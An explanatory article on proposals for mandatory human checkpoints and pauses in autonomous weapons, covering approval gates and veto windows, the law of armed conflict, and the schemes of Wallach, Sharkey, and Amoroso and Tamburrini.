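# Ethical pauses and mandatory human decision points in autonomous weapons: proposals and practical limits

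## What is a mandatory human decision point in an attack?

A mandatory human decision point, or checkpoint, is a set moment in an attack when a person must review what a weapon is about to do. If a rule also sets how long the review must last, the checkpoint is a pause. Ethicists, humanitarian organisations and some governments have proposed checkpoints for weapons that can find and strike targets by themselves, and some weapons already in service have them.

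The US military defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator, where "engage" means attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that a 2023 revision kept the 2012 wording but dropped "human" before "operator". The definition does not require artificial intelligence. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts the landmine as arguably one of the oldest autonomous weapons. Like the user of a more advanced system, a person who lays a mine does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

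A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the decision to attack, at least formally, to a person. Such a system already has a human decision point, and the dispute is over whether the person does any real checking. A remotely operated drone is not necessarily autonomous either, because its operator may make every decision about targets and force, as the Turkish broadcaster A News noted in a report on the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

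Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 and have produced many formulas for the human role, such as "meaningful human control". Despite the variety of formulas, Boulanin and colleagues found agreement that people must exert some control over force in specific attacks, but disagreement over how and when. A mandatory human decision point, or checkpoint, is one way to specify when people must exert that control.

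The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. It targets radars by homing in on their emissions. In its brochure *HARPY* (2025), IAI calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and a fire-and-forget weapon. Crews can launch it without knowing where the enemy's radar is, according to Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, a vendor's page. IAI also makes closely related weapons that keep an operator in contact, so the same basic weapon exists both with and without a human decision late in the attack.

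### One attack, stage by stage

Suppose a commander wants to use an autonomous munition to destroy the air-defence radars along a stretch of coast before sending aircraft across it. The earliest human decisions came years before, when engineers fixed the munition's target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target. Lawyers then reviewed the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A reviewer at this stage can change the behaviour of every copy of the munition, for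 example by removing from the profile a type of radar that civilian airports also use. But the reviewer cannot assess the conditions along this coast on the day of the attack, so Boulanin and colleagues hold that human involvement at earlier stages is no substitute for control at the point of use.

The next stage is planning, when decision-support software may sift intercepted signals and rank the likely radar sites. With an ordinary guided missile, a person would then choose one of those sites. A Harpy's planners can choose only a kind of emission, a search area and a period of time.

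The next step is activation, which for a loitering munition means launch. With the Harpy, this is the last human decision. Lawyers disagree about whether the attack begins at launch. Boulanin and colleagues think it does, because anything in the search area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on, even before the seeker detects it. Another reading is that an attack begins whenever the weapon detects or selects a target. The dispute matters because several legal duties apply only to "attacks". If the attack starts at launch, the person who launches the munition must answer for everything it may encounter during its flight. If it starts at detection, each radar the munition detects brings a new attack and requires a new assessment, which no human is there to make once a Harpy has been launched.

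Some time later the seeker picks up an emission that fits. This is target nomination, a natural point for a person to check whether the source is an enemy radar. Release is the moment when the weapon is committed to the strike. A bomb leaves the aircraft, or a loitering munition, which is aircraft and warhead in one, starts its dive. At release the reviewer has a narrower and more urgent decision to make, which is whether to strike this target now, given what is currently around it. In a quick attack, nomination and release may fall within the same few seconds, and one person may make both decisions with a single button press.

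An operator may still be able to abort in flight. IAI lists "abort and re-attack" among the features of the Mini Harpy, a 50-kilogram munition that carries a camera and a radar seeker and can fly for at least 80 minutes. Janes reported the company's claim that the weapon gives operators control "up to the last moment", which is a manufacturer's description of a design aim. How useful that control is in a given attack depends on how long the dive lasts and whether the operator can see anything that would justify stopping.

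The last stage is damage assessment. A person who reviews the damage can stop a second munition from going to the same place and pass on lessons for later missions, but cannot undo the first strike.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers describe the operator's role in relation to a loop, the cycle of finding, choosing and striking a target. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop supervises the weapon and can stop it, but the weapon can attack without approval. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is activated.

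Boulanin and colleagues describe robotic sentry guns that work with a person in the loop. When the gun detects a target, it passes control to a command centre, where someone decides whether to fire. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, uses the close-in guns that protect ships and bases against missiles as an example of a person on the loop. Normally an operator picks which incoming missiles or aircraft to shoot at. If too many arrive at once, the operator switches the gun to an automatic mode but keeps an override switch. A Harpy in flight has nobody in or on the loop. The Mini Harpy can operate either with a "man in the loop" or fully autonomously.

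These labels depend on where in the process one starts counting human decisions. A person did decide to launch the Harpy, and Horowitz argues that for simple munitions this decision matters most morally. Someone chose to fire, presumably with sufficient information, so he sees no significant ethical difference between an autonomous munition, a semi-autonomous one (which attacks only targets that an operator has selected) and arguably even a bullet. The work of Boulanin and colleagues implies that the information differs in kind, because a rifleman knows whom he is shooting at, while the crew that launches a Harpy knows only what type of target it will hit. Horowitz's argument is strongest for a short flight over a small area that the crew has just watched, and it weakens as the search gets longer or covers a larger area.

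### What happens if nobody answers

Two checkpoints can both put a human "in control" and still produce opposite results, depending on what the weapon does if the person does nothing or if the radio link between them fails.

| Type | If the person does nothing | If the link fails | The radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | No attack | No attack | Circles until someone says yes or its endurance runs out |
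| Veto window | The attack goes ahead when the window closes | The attack goes ahead, unless designers made lost contact count as a "no" | Reports the radar, waits out the window, dives |
| Minimum delay | Depends on the gate or veto that goes with it | The timer keeps running; the rest depends on the gate or veto | Keeps circling for a required interval before any dive |
| Abort option | The attack continues | The attack continues, unless a fail-safe ends it | Dives, and turns away if an order arrives in time |

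Under the US definition, a weapon with an approval gate is not operating autonomously because it cannot attack without further human approval, whereas one with a veto window is operating autonomously under supervision because it attacks unless a human stops it. The Mini Harpy can work either way. When the US Department of Defense decides which systems need senior approval, it treats a system with both modes as an autonomous weapon.

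A minimum delay is a required interval between a machine's recommendation and the resulting attack. Unlike the other decision points, it doesn't itself involve a decision. It can prevent an operator from approving an attack immediately when combined with an approval gate, or guarantee time to veto one when combined with a veto window. Without either, a munition might circle for five minutes and then do what it would have done without the delay, though civilians may have moved into or out of the way in the meantime.

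Unlike a veto window, an abort option lets the operator stop the attack at any point but does not require them to consider whether to do so. Strictly speaking, an abort button is therefore a mandatory decision point only if a rule requires someone to watch the weapon's dive and decide whether to abort.

It matters what a weapon does when it loses its link to the human operator, because an enemy can jam that link. Jamming an approval gate disarms the weapon, which puts the side using it at a military disadvantage. Jamming a veto window or an abort option removes the human but leaves the weapon armed, which endangers anyone near the target. The Harop, a larger relative of the Harpy, has a remote operator who can call off an attack. Palladyne AI advertises immunity to satellite-navigation jamming, which helps the munition determine its position but does not guarantee that an order to abort will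 get through.

Designers can reduce the effect of a lost link. Boulanin and colleagues report that some autonomous weapons have fail-safes that make them deactivate, cancel the mission or destroy themselves in situations outside their programming. Under US Department of Defense policy, a system that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end it or get further input from an operator before continuing. For a radar-hunting munition, this would amount to a checkpoint that appears only when needed, such as when wind has carried the munition beyond its search area.

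### What the reviewer has to check

The person at a decision point is there to apply international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Three of its duties governing attacks matter here, and Additional Protocol I of 1977 sets out all three.

*Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage.

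*Proportionality* forbids attacking a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

*Precautions* are the practical steps: doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancelling or suspending an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

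Distinction is the easiest of the three for a radar-hunting munition. An air-defence radar is a military object by its nature and usually remains one throughout the munition's flight. Proportionality is harder because the seeker homes on radio emissions, which don't show who is nearby. Horowitz, who defends such munitions, concedes that a Harpy will destroy its radar whether the radar sits on a military base or on top of a school.

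The balance between civilian harm and military advantage can also shift after launch. Palladyne AI puts the Harop's endurance at nine hours, long enough for an empty school to fill and empty again. If the commander has already called off the air raid, destroying a radar on that coast gains much less than the planners assumed, and harm that was acceptable at launch may now be excessive. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006), writing as a legal adviser at the ICRC, notes that attackers must update their information on a target if time has passed between planning and attack, and that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack can apply even after launch.

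In his example, from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, a pilot had already launched a weapon at an enemy radar when he noticed a church close by. He steered the weapon off the target and let it explode in the woods. The abort worked because the pilot was watching, could still guide the weapon and had somewhere harmless to send it, whereas a Harpy would have flown on to the radar.

A second case from the same campaign looks more like a pause. On 14 April 1999, after a series of strikes on a convoy, NATO planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large columns. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, learned that the convoy mixed military and civilian vehicles, and cancelled the attack. Quéguiner approves of the suspension but says the doubts should have arisen before the first wave. No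 rule required planners to stop at that point, as a mandatory checkpoint would.

Lawyers disagree about whether a human has to do this checking, according to Boulanin and colleagues. One group sees only a technical limit and holds that the more sophisticated the weapon, the less its user needs to control during an attack. The other holds that proportionality weighs civilian lives against military gain, which have no common unit, and that the law leaves this judgement to people however good the machine becomes. Both groups accept, for now, that users need some control over the weapon's settings, surroundings and operation. Boulanin and colleagues themselves conclude that the law seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable environments.

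A practical objection to putting the proportionality check late in the attack is that the operator who sees the school may not know what destroying the radar is worth to the campaign, while the planner who does know cannot see the school. Quéguiner discusses the same problem for tank crews and pilots in large operations, and rejects some lawyers' view that the whole assessment should be left to those who give the orders. A tank driver who finds a crowd of fleeing civilians under the bridge he has orders to destroy must at least hold fire until they can leave, or ask for confirmation in light of what he has seen. Asking takes time, however, and an operator who first sees the school when the munition is already diving can only abort or let it hit. A checkpoint that leaves time to ask therefore has to come before release.

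## What did Wendell Wallach propose?

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University and the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, thinks a person should approve each attack at the time it happens. In the terms used above, this is an approval gate just before release. He has also warned that governments have only a few years to restrict autonomous weapons before armies come to depend on them. The approval rule would bind soldiers in the minutes before a strike, while the warning is about when governments should make policy. A government could heed the warning without adopting the rule, for example by banning a class of weapons outright, or it could adopt the rule years later than Wallach thinks is necessary.

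### The 2012 draft order

Wallach came to weapons from machine ethics, the study of how to build computers sensitive to moral considerations, on which he and the philosopher Colin Allen wrote *Moral Machines*. In October 2010 both men attended a workshop in Berlin that issued the first formal call for a ban on lethal autonomous robots. Wallach thought of a presidential order on 18 February 2012, while waiting for a flight in Washington, he recalls in a book excerpt that Salon published as *Killer robots are coming next* (2015). Within days he was circulating a draft in which the president would declare that weapons able to initiate lethal force by themselves violate the law of armed conflict. The draft went around military and executive circles, according to Yale Scientific's *Restricting the Robotic Arms Race* (2014), but Wallach still listed it as unpublished in 2017.

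In *Terminating the Terminator*, Wallach (2013) proposed a presidential order that would apply to any deliberate attack by fully autonomous weaponry, with lethal or nonlethal force. A responsible person would always have to be in the loop for an offensive strike that harms a human. The president would present the order as a statement of existing law, so it would need no new treaty. Wallach expected NATO to follow soon and a wider agreement to come later.

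The shortcut has two weaknesses. As the previous section explained, lawyers disagree about whether existing law requires a human to do the checking, so a president who declared the matter settled would be taking a side in that dispute. O'Connell, who reports Wallach's proposal in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, argues that an affirmative treaty ban would strengthen the norm. An executive order is also easy to undo. Discussing the Biden administration's AI policies in Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity* (2024), Wallach himself said that presidential initiatives can disappear when a new president takes office.

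In November 2012 the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, which promised thorough testing of autonomous weapons. Wallach was unconvinced, because during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan the defence secretary had authorised new drones before the military had fully tested them. He thought the directive should have declared a five-year moratorium on deployment. This is the closest he came to proposing a pause, though it would have delayed the fielding of weapons without changing how an individual attack was conducted. He thought a moratorium would give the United States time to explore the legal questions with its allies and would warn contractors that they had no ready buyer. He also conceded that nobody expected autonomous weapons capable of precision targeting within five years, and that a moratorium was unlikely to reassure other countries.

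Wallach said the order received little support. He was still pressing for it in February 2016, when The Fiscal Times' *Three Steps the U.S. Can Take to Stop Killer Robots* quoted him as saying that a robot can respond in milliseconds, while a person needs roughly 250 milliseconds and often much longer.

### The inflection point

Wallach uses "inflection point" to mean a period when people can still change a technology's course without undue difficulty or expense. He developed the idea in response to the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge observed in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control early on, but that by the time its harms come to light, it is often too entrenched in the economy and society to control easily. In *A Dangerous Master* (2015), Carnegie Council's transcript of a talk launching his book of the same name, Wallach rejects the idea that people must act either too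 early or too late. He says every technology passes through periods when a small change of course can lead over time to a very different outcome.

One of Wallach's examples is the US Supreme Court's 2013 decision that human genes were not patentable. At the time, people believed that patents already covered 44 percent of human genes. Wallach thinks this one decision altered the course of genomics.

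Wallach thought there was still time to limit autonomous weapons because most of them did not yet exist. That opportunity would end once major powers planned their defence around them, which in 2015 he thought could happen "within a matter of a few years". He argued that military research funding was giving companies and countries an interest in defeating any limits, and that their influence would grow during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. In the United States, plans announced in 2014 would cut personnel and replace half of the bombers on aircraft carriers with a version of the X-47B, an unmanned jet that had already landed on a carrier by itself. Wallach also expected some country to deploy crude autonomous weapons first, which would give the United States and NATO a reason to build better ones.

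Wallach offers no test for when an inflection point has passed, and he uses the term loosely. In Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), he spoke of a "difficult inflection point" at which technology moves fast and people are bad at taming it, and in 2024 he said that society as a whole was at an inflection point. In these later remarks he means a time of upheaval rather than an opening for policy, so they don't show that he kept moving the deadline for weapons. His 2015 account does suggest a rough criterion, though, based on whether major powers have begun to plan their forces around autonomous weapons.

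In the abstract of a talk, Wallach (2011) wrote that the tasks of oversight include noticing inflection points before they pass, watching for technological thresholds and coordinating the parties involved. He and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, designed a governance coordinating committee to do such work. It would monitor a field, flag gaps in its oversight and look for remedies. Wherever possible, it would favour "soft governance", meaning industry standards, professional codes and insurance policies, because these adapt faster than legislation. They suggested a trial in artificial intelligence and robotics, in synthetic biology, or in both.

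Wallach acknowledged that soft governance is hard to enforce and that he and Marchant had not settled who would fund such a committee or give it authority. These gaps matter more for weapons than for most technologies, because an army under threat has strong reasons to ignore a voluntary code. Wallach later tried to build similar arrangements internationally. According to a Carnegie Council article on large language models, he convened an International Congress for the Governance of AI, which was due to meet in Prague when COVID-19 struck. It met online in 2021 instead.

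### Approval for each attack

By 2017 Wallach had shifted his focus from when to act to what a ban should require. That year he published a ten-point plan, *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*. Diplomats at the UN talks had been arguing over how to define autonomy, which Wallach thought had mostly obscured the issue. He proposed starting instead with the moral principle that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans, and leaving the marginal cases for later.

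The second point of the plan requires designated military personnel to give "real-time authorization" before a weapon kills a combatant or destroys a target that might contain both combatants and non-combatants. Neither delegating a kill order in advance nor having an operator on the loop meets this requirement. Governments at the talks were using "meaningful human control" to mean anything from an order given before deployment to a person's involvement in each strike, so Wallach wanted the phrase tied to the stricter meaning. He had made the same demand in Carnegie Council's *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where he said that people must be present when the crucial decision is made and must not simply have handed it to the machine "hours or weeks beforehand".

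If a radar site might have people in it, a Harpy attack on it would break the rule, and the Mini Harpy could comply only with a person in the loop. Giving a person time to veto the attack would not satisfy the rule either, however much time they had.

Wallach's rule sets no minimum time for the person's decision and does not specify what information they must have. Read literally, it would allow an operator to approve a strike half a second after the request appeared, although one of his examples requires more than a quick approval.

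Wallach imagines loading BigDog, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, with explosives and sending it by satellite navigation to blow up a military outpost. While the robot is on its way, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians. Even if the person who sent it chose a lawful target on good information and the robot works as designed, it would blow up a hospital, because the outpost's use changed after the last human decision.

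Wallach says that under a strong definition of meaningful human control, someone would have to inspect the location at the last minute before the explosives could detonate. The robot might stop near the site and send pictures to an operator, who would see the patients and refuse permission. A check halfway through the journey could come too early to catch the change. The existing legal duty to cancel would not be enough, because a commander who cannot see the site may never learn that it has changed.

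Wallach's example doesn't depend on advanced AI. He calls the robot a "dumb" autonomous weapon and suggests that people should perhaps fear such weapons as much as intelligent ones. Under the US definition, the robot arguably isn't autonomous, since a person selected the location.

Wallach recognises that this breadth creates a problem. A cruise missile also travels to a target that somebody chose earlier, and commanders can do little or nothing to change its effect after launch. If the inspection rule covers the robot, it is hard to see why it should exempt the missile. Wallach predicts that states will demand a definition that separates autonomous weapons from the ones they already have, but he doesn't provide one. One possible dividing line is whether the weapon can delay its attack while someone looks at the target. A ground robot can stand still and a loitering munition can circle, but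 a cruise missile generally has to keep flying towards its target. This distinction would make last-minute inspection practical for some weapons without requiring states to give up the rest, though it would leave the hospital exposed to a missile.

### Exceptions and the burden of proof

Wallach accepts that some weapons must act without human approval. Missile-defence systems such as the American Aegis and Israel's Iron Dome can intercept an incoming missile before a person would have time to decide. His 2017 plan also allows other exceptions.

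| Use or weapon | Wallach's view in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Shooting down unmanned incoming missiles | A necessary exception |
| Protecting refugees | States would probably accept an exception |
| Fighting where there are no non-combatants | States would need to debate it |
| Attacking only unmanned targets, such as unmanned submarines | Might qualify |
| Launching nuclear warheads | States must prohibit it |
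| Weapons that can alter their own programming | Foolhardy to deploy |

An exemption for defensive weapons is open to abuse because, as Wallach wrote in 2015, the difference between defence and offence is often just the direction in which the weapon points. In 2017 he addressed this by defining the exception by use, so that it covers a system only when it is firing at unmanned incoming missiles. This is narrower than his position in the 2015 book excerpt, where he wrote that a ban would not affect weapons that serve as a last line of defence in an area of known hostility. His example was the Samsung Techwin sentry gun on the border between North and South Korea, which can shoot people. The 2017 plan does not mention sentry guns.

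Wallach proposes pointing to the most alarming weapons to win support for a broad ban, then adding exceptions through an agreed mechanism. A state petitioning for an exception would carry the burden of proof and have to ensure that the weapon is controllable and that someone will be accountable for it. In his 2015 talk, he had complained that the United States usually does the opposite with new technology and waits for something to go wrong.

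His account of software testing implies that this burden would be heavy. Each corrected error or added feature can change how a system behaves and may require another round of extensive tests, which no military can repeat indefinitely. Learning systems are even harder to test, because what they learn can alter the algorithm itself. A missile interceptor with a fixed program might meet the standard, but a weapon that learns in the field almost certainly could not. Wallach doesn't say who would judge a petition or how reliable a weapon would have to be. If the states that build these weapons ran the process, they could approve exceptions until little of the ban remained.

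### Is killing by machine wrong in itself?

The approval rule rests on a stronger moral claim. Wallach argues that the offensive use of machines that select targets and initiate lethal force is *malum in se*, wrong in itself, like rape or the use of biological weapons. If so, it would be unjustified even if it saved lives overall. He responds to those who doubt that humanity can recognise a new evil by pointing out that the ancient Romans accepted slavery.

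Wallach's reasons are that machines can't reliably tell combatants from civilians, have no empathy, and lack the judgement to weigh civilian casualties against military aims. He also argues that their actions are unpredictable and that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has worked on programming robots to obey the law of armed conflict. According to Wallach, Arkin expects them to do better than human soldiers because "the bar is so low", and cites research from the US Surgeon General's Office which found that most soldiers would not report a comrade even for an atrocity. Wallach calls him "a little naïve". He says such robots would be usable only in very tightly constrained circumstances, because nobody knows how to give them the awareness needed to spot, for example, a terrorist dressed as a villager. Wallach admits that people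 aren't very good at this either.

If Arkin is right about what engineers can achieve, Wallach's objections about machines' abilities no longer hold. But those objections show at most that machine killing is wrong while machines do it badly, not that it is wrong in itself. Wallach's reply has the same limit, since it is a prediction about engineering that better machines could prove wrong. He seems to see this, because he adds that if robots ever become ethical actors who can bear responsibility, people can then debate whether they are still machines and whether they deserve some form of legal personhood.

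His point about responsibility holds despite Arkin's reply, because a court can't punish a robot, however accurate its aim. The natural response is that the commander who sent the robot is responsible, as with any other weapon. But that response affects the argument that these weapons disrespect an enemy's humanity. In *Robots and respect*, Rob Sparrow, a critic of the weapons who helped found the group that organised the Berlin workshop, suggests that the strongest version of this argument depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, the argument has to rest on what respect requires, which is largely a matter of convention. Sparrow still thinks that what people express through such conventions may be crucial to the ethics of how they treat their enemies.

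Wallach's principle depends on the same distinction, because under it a weapon is wrong only when the machine, rather than a person, makes the choice. He expects a "never-ending debate" about when a weapon is an extension of human will. Real-time authorisation helps answer that question because it identifies a person who chose this target at this time and can be asked why.

The proposed exceptions are a bigger problem for the claim. Missile defence is consistent with it, since an interceptor aimed at an unmanned missile isn't meant to kill anybody. But an autonomous weapon that guards refugees might have to kill their attackers, and Wallach expects states to allow such weapons. Nobody would propose a similar exception for rape. His principle therefore works better as a strong presumption against machine killing than as an absolute prohibition.

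A presumption has to be weighed against the good the weapons might do. Anderson and Waxman, in a paper on law and ethics for autonomous weapons, argue that a ban risks giving up automation that could make force more precise and less harmful to civilians. Wallach replies that this reasoning is short-sighted because it ignores what happens once many countries have robotic armies and leaders can start wars without risking their own troops. He also doubts that it is easy to measure whether a weapon is more reliable than a soldier, since benchmarks from real combat would be hard to collect. He allows, though, that realistic simulations might show machines outperforming people.

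Even if a machine obeyed the law better than soldiers do, that alone would not make the human checkpoint redundant. If the software blocked attacks on hospitals and a person also had to approve every strike, either could prevent such an attack. To reject that arrangement, Arkin's supporters would have to show that the human check does more harm than good, for example because the delay lets an enemy fire first. Wallach favours this kind of partnership and compares it to an airliner, which computers largely fly while a trained pilot keeps the final decision. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot mostly supervises the autopilot, and Wallach rejects supervision as insufficient in his 2017 plan.

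### "Appears impossible"

In February 2023 Wallach told delegates at REAIM, a summit in The Hague on responsible AI in the military domain, that meaningful human control of autonomous weapons "appears impossible". Wallach (2023) gave his reasons in *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?*. He argued that control throughout a munition's life would need vast and costly infrastructure, and that any system that learns would need almost constant testing. Smaller countries and armed groups could meanwhile build such weapons from commercial parts and software.

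Generals at the summit said that human control would be meaningful because responsible commanders would decide when to deploy the weapons. In response, Wallach imagines a commander under time pressure who sends an autonomous drone with a powerful munition, knowing that it has an 87 percent chance of success. The commander doesn't know that there is also a 1 percent chance that the drone will cause an unintended escalation of the conflict. Wallach doubts that anyone would hold the commander accountable for such an escalation, given the high expectation of success and the appeal to national security.

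The essay is compatible with Wallach's moral demand in 2017 that no weapon kill without real-time approval. In 2023 he said that people cannot properly control weapons that select and destroy targets by themselves. A weapon that must wait for approval is not autonomous in that sense. If people cannot control weapons that fire without approval, that is a further reason to prohibit them.

His later argument weakens the idea that an approval gate is enough. In 2017 he focused on the moment of killing, but by 2023 he was asking for control over the munition's whole life. An operator who approves a target can't tell from the screen whether an update last month made the targeting software less reliable. Nor can the operator weigh a risk of escalation that nobody has identified, so the commander's 1 percent would remain even if someone had to approve the drone's final attack. On this view, real-time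 authorisation is necessary for meaningful control but doesn't guarantee it. The 2023 essay also makes the exceptions harder to defend, because a state can't prove that a weapon is controllable if control is impossible. Wallach doesn't say whether his pessimism extends to missile defence.

He had also become more doubtful about enforcement. In 2017 he argued that a ban would be worth having even if states violated it, because it would stigmatise the weapons and slow an arms race. In 2023 he reported that security strategists had little confidence that a ban would work, because compliance would be difficult to verify. He nevertheless urged governments to use the REAIM process, which he said might be the last opportunity to agree on standards limiting autonomous weapons.

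Wallach was no more hopeful in a 2024 interview. He noted that the United States and China both said they wanted strong international governance of AI, but he doubted this because of what he had heard about how they behaved in private. In a new preface to the reissued *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach (2024) regrets that he wrote too little about the power of technology companies, and he doesn't return to weapons. REAIM has since weakened. The United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign the joint declaration at its third summit, in Spain, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from CIGI, a Canadian think tank.

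## Which kinds of checkpoint have been proposed for which weapons?

Wallach would apply the same requirement, real-time authorisation, to almost every weapon that kills people. Other writers have proposed more detailed schemes, but they disagree about how carefully the reviewer must think, which weapons need less review, and whether a person must make the last check before an attack.

### Sharkey's five levels

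In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), written for delegates to the UN talks, Noel Sharkey ranks weapons by how much of the targeting a person does. Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted the ranking from research on how operators supervise machines.

At Sharkey's level 1, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. He calls this the ideal and sets five conditions for it. The commander or operator must be fully aware of what is in the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice changes since planning, take an active part in thinking the attack through, have enough time to weigh its necessity and likely harm, and have a quick way to suspend or abort it. He doesn't say how much time is enough.

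At level 2, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. Sharkey would accept this if the person deliberates about each target. He is wary of ranked lists because a hurried or distracted operator tends to choose the one at the top.

At level 3, the program picks a target and a person must approve it. This ordinary approval gate would satisfy Wallach, but Sharkey rejects it. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators with this kind of control became significantly less accurate.

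At level 4, the program picks a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. Sharkey thinks the time pressure leaves that person no room to doubt the program's choice. He also objects that letting the attack go ahead unless someone intervenes undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians. He also rejects level 5, where the program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement, as the Harpy does after launch.

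His verdicts rest on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Stress and hurry disrupt deliberation, and people relying on automatic thinking then jump to conclusions, suppress doubt, invent intentions and ignore missing evidence. A hurried observer might see people loading muckrakes onto a truck and take the tools for rifles. Or he might take a man firing a rifle for an enemy, when a quick look around would show that the man is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

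Levels 2 and 3 differ less than Sharkey's verdicts suggest. If a munition finds only one radar, the operator can only approve or reject that target, as at level 3. An operator with a clear picture of that radar and ten minutes to think is better placed to decide than one who has ten seconds to choose among six. Sharkey's five conditions are therefore a better guide than the number of options the operator is given.

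Sharkey's scheme also takes no account of what the weapon is shooting at. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles fails his test, although missiles carry no civilians and the crew may die if the gun waits. His guidelines contain no exception for such weapons, though he could argue for one on the grounds that his conditions exist to protect people from mistaken attacks and matter little when the target is a missile.

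### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer at the University of Cagliari, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher at the University of Naples, tried to supply the exceptions. They began with "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 had promoted since 2013 and that governments liked partly because it was vague. To make it more precise, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, ask what the person is there to do. They give three answers:

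- *Fail-safe:* the person prevents unlawful attacks when the machine goes wrong. Image-recognition software can make strange mistakes that a human would easily spot.
- *Accountability:* someone must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility. Otherwise commanders, programmers and manufacturers can each plead that they played a limited part, and a court may find nobody with the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires.
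- *Moral agency:* a human being, rather than a machine, makes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

A check can serve one of these purposes and fail another. An operator who approves every strike without looking gives a court someone to question but does nothing to stop a mistaken attack.

Amoroso and Tamburrini keep Sharkey's five levels with small changes. For instance, they describe level 4 as a person supervising the weapon with the power to override it, and don't mention a time limit. They would require every weapon to operate at level 1 or 2 by default, so a person must find the target or choose it from several. States could allow less control only by agreeing internationally on an "if-then" rule. The "if" part specifies the mission, its location and how the weapon works, and the "then" part gives the level of control required.

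Under one proposal, approval of a single proposed target (level 3) may be enough if planners already know that the target exists and where it is, because people have in effect chosen it. It may also be enough for targets that turn up during a mission in a simple, well-understood setting, if a person confirms that no civilians are there. Supervision with an override (level 4) may be enough for systems that defend places or vehicles with people in them, such as Iron Dome, the American Phalanx gun and the German MANTIS system, which shoot down incoming rockets or missiles.

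A later version narrowed the exception for defensive systems to those that fire only at objects. This excludes robotic sentry guns that defend occupied positions but may shoot people. In an area without civilians, such a gun would need a person's approval before each attack, so that someone could check whether the target was wounded or surrendering.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 in all cases. They also call for more control over weapons that can loiter, learn or swarm (coordinate with many other machines), because each of these features makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

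The checkpoint required for a munition sent to destroy radars along a coast depends on what the planners know. If they have mapped every radar, they have a case for letting an operator approve each attack the munition proposes. If they know only the type of emission and the area to search, the munition loiters while searching for targets that nobody has yet identified, and an operator would then have to choose from the radars it reports. A Harpy would be forbidden in either case because it cannot refer targets to an operator.

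The history of the Brimstone, a British missile, weakens armies' possible objection that the scheme would take away weapons they already own and consider lawful. An early version could only search for targets by itself within an area its operator had set. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently sought a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

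Getting states to agree is a harder problem. The UN talks work by consensus, and states are likely to argue over a phrase such as "structured scenario" and which stretches of desert or sea qualify. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that countries that rely on missile defence will accept a strict default more easily if exceptions are possible. Under that default, a failure to agree on an exception would also leave more human control in place. Until states adopt the default, however, deadlock leaves them free to carry on as they are.

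### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

Sharkey, Amoroso and Tamburrini focus on what the operator does. In the SIPRI and ICRC study, Boulanin and colleagues start from the user's uncertainty about what an autonomous weapon will hit. They count any measure that reduces this uncertainty as a form of control, whether or not someone is watching the weapon.

They divide these measures into three groups. *Controls on the weapon* include fail-safes and limits on its targets, area of operation, operating time and the damage it can do. *Controls on the environment* keep civilians away, for example through barriers, warnings or a zone closed to civilian ships and aircraft. *Controls through human-machine interaction* let people supervise the weapon and intervene. According to *Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022), a report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, governments and experts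 widely considered these three kinds of control to be practical limits on autonomous weapons.

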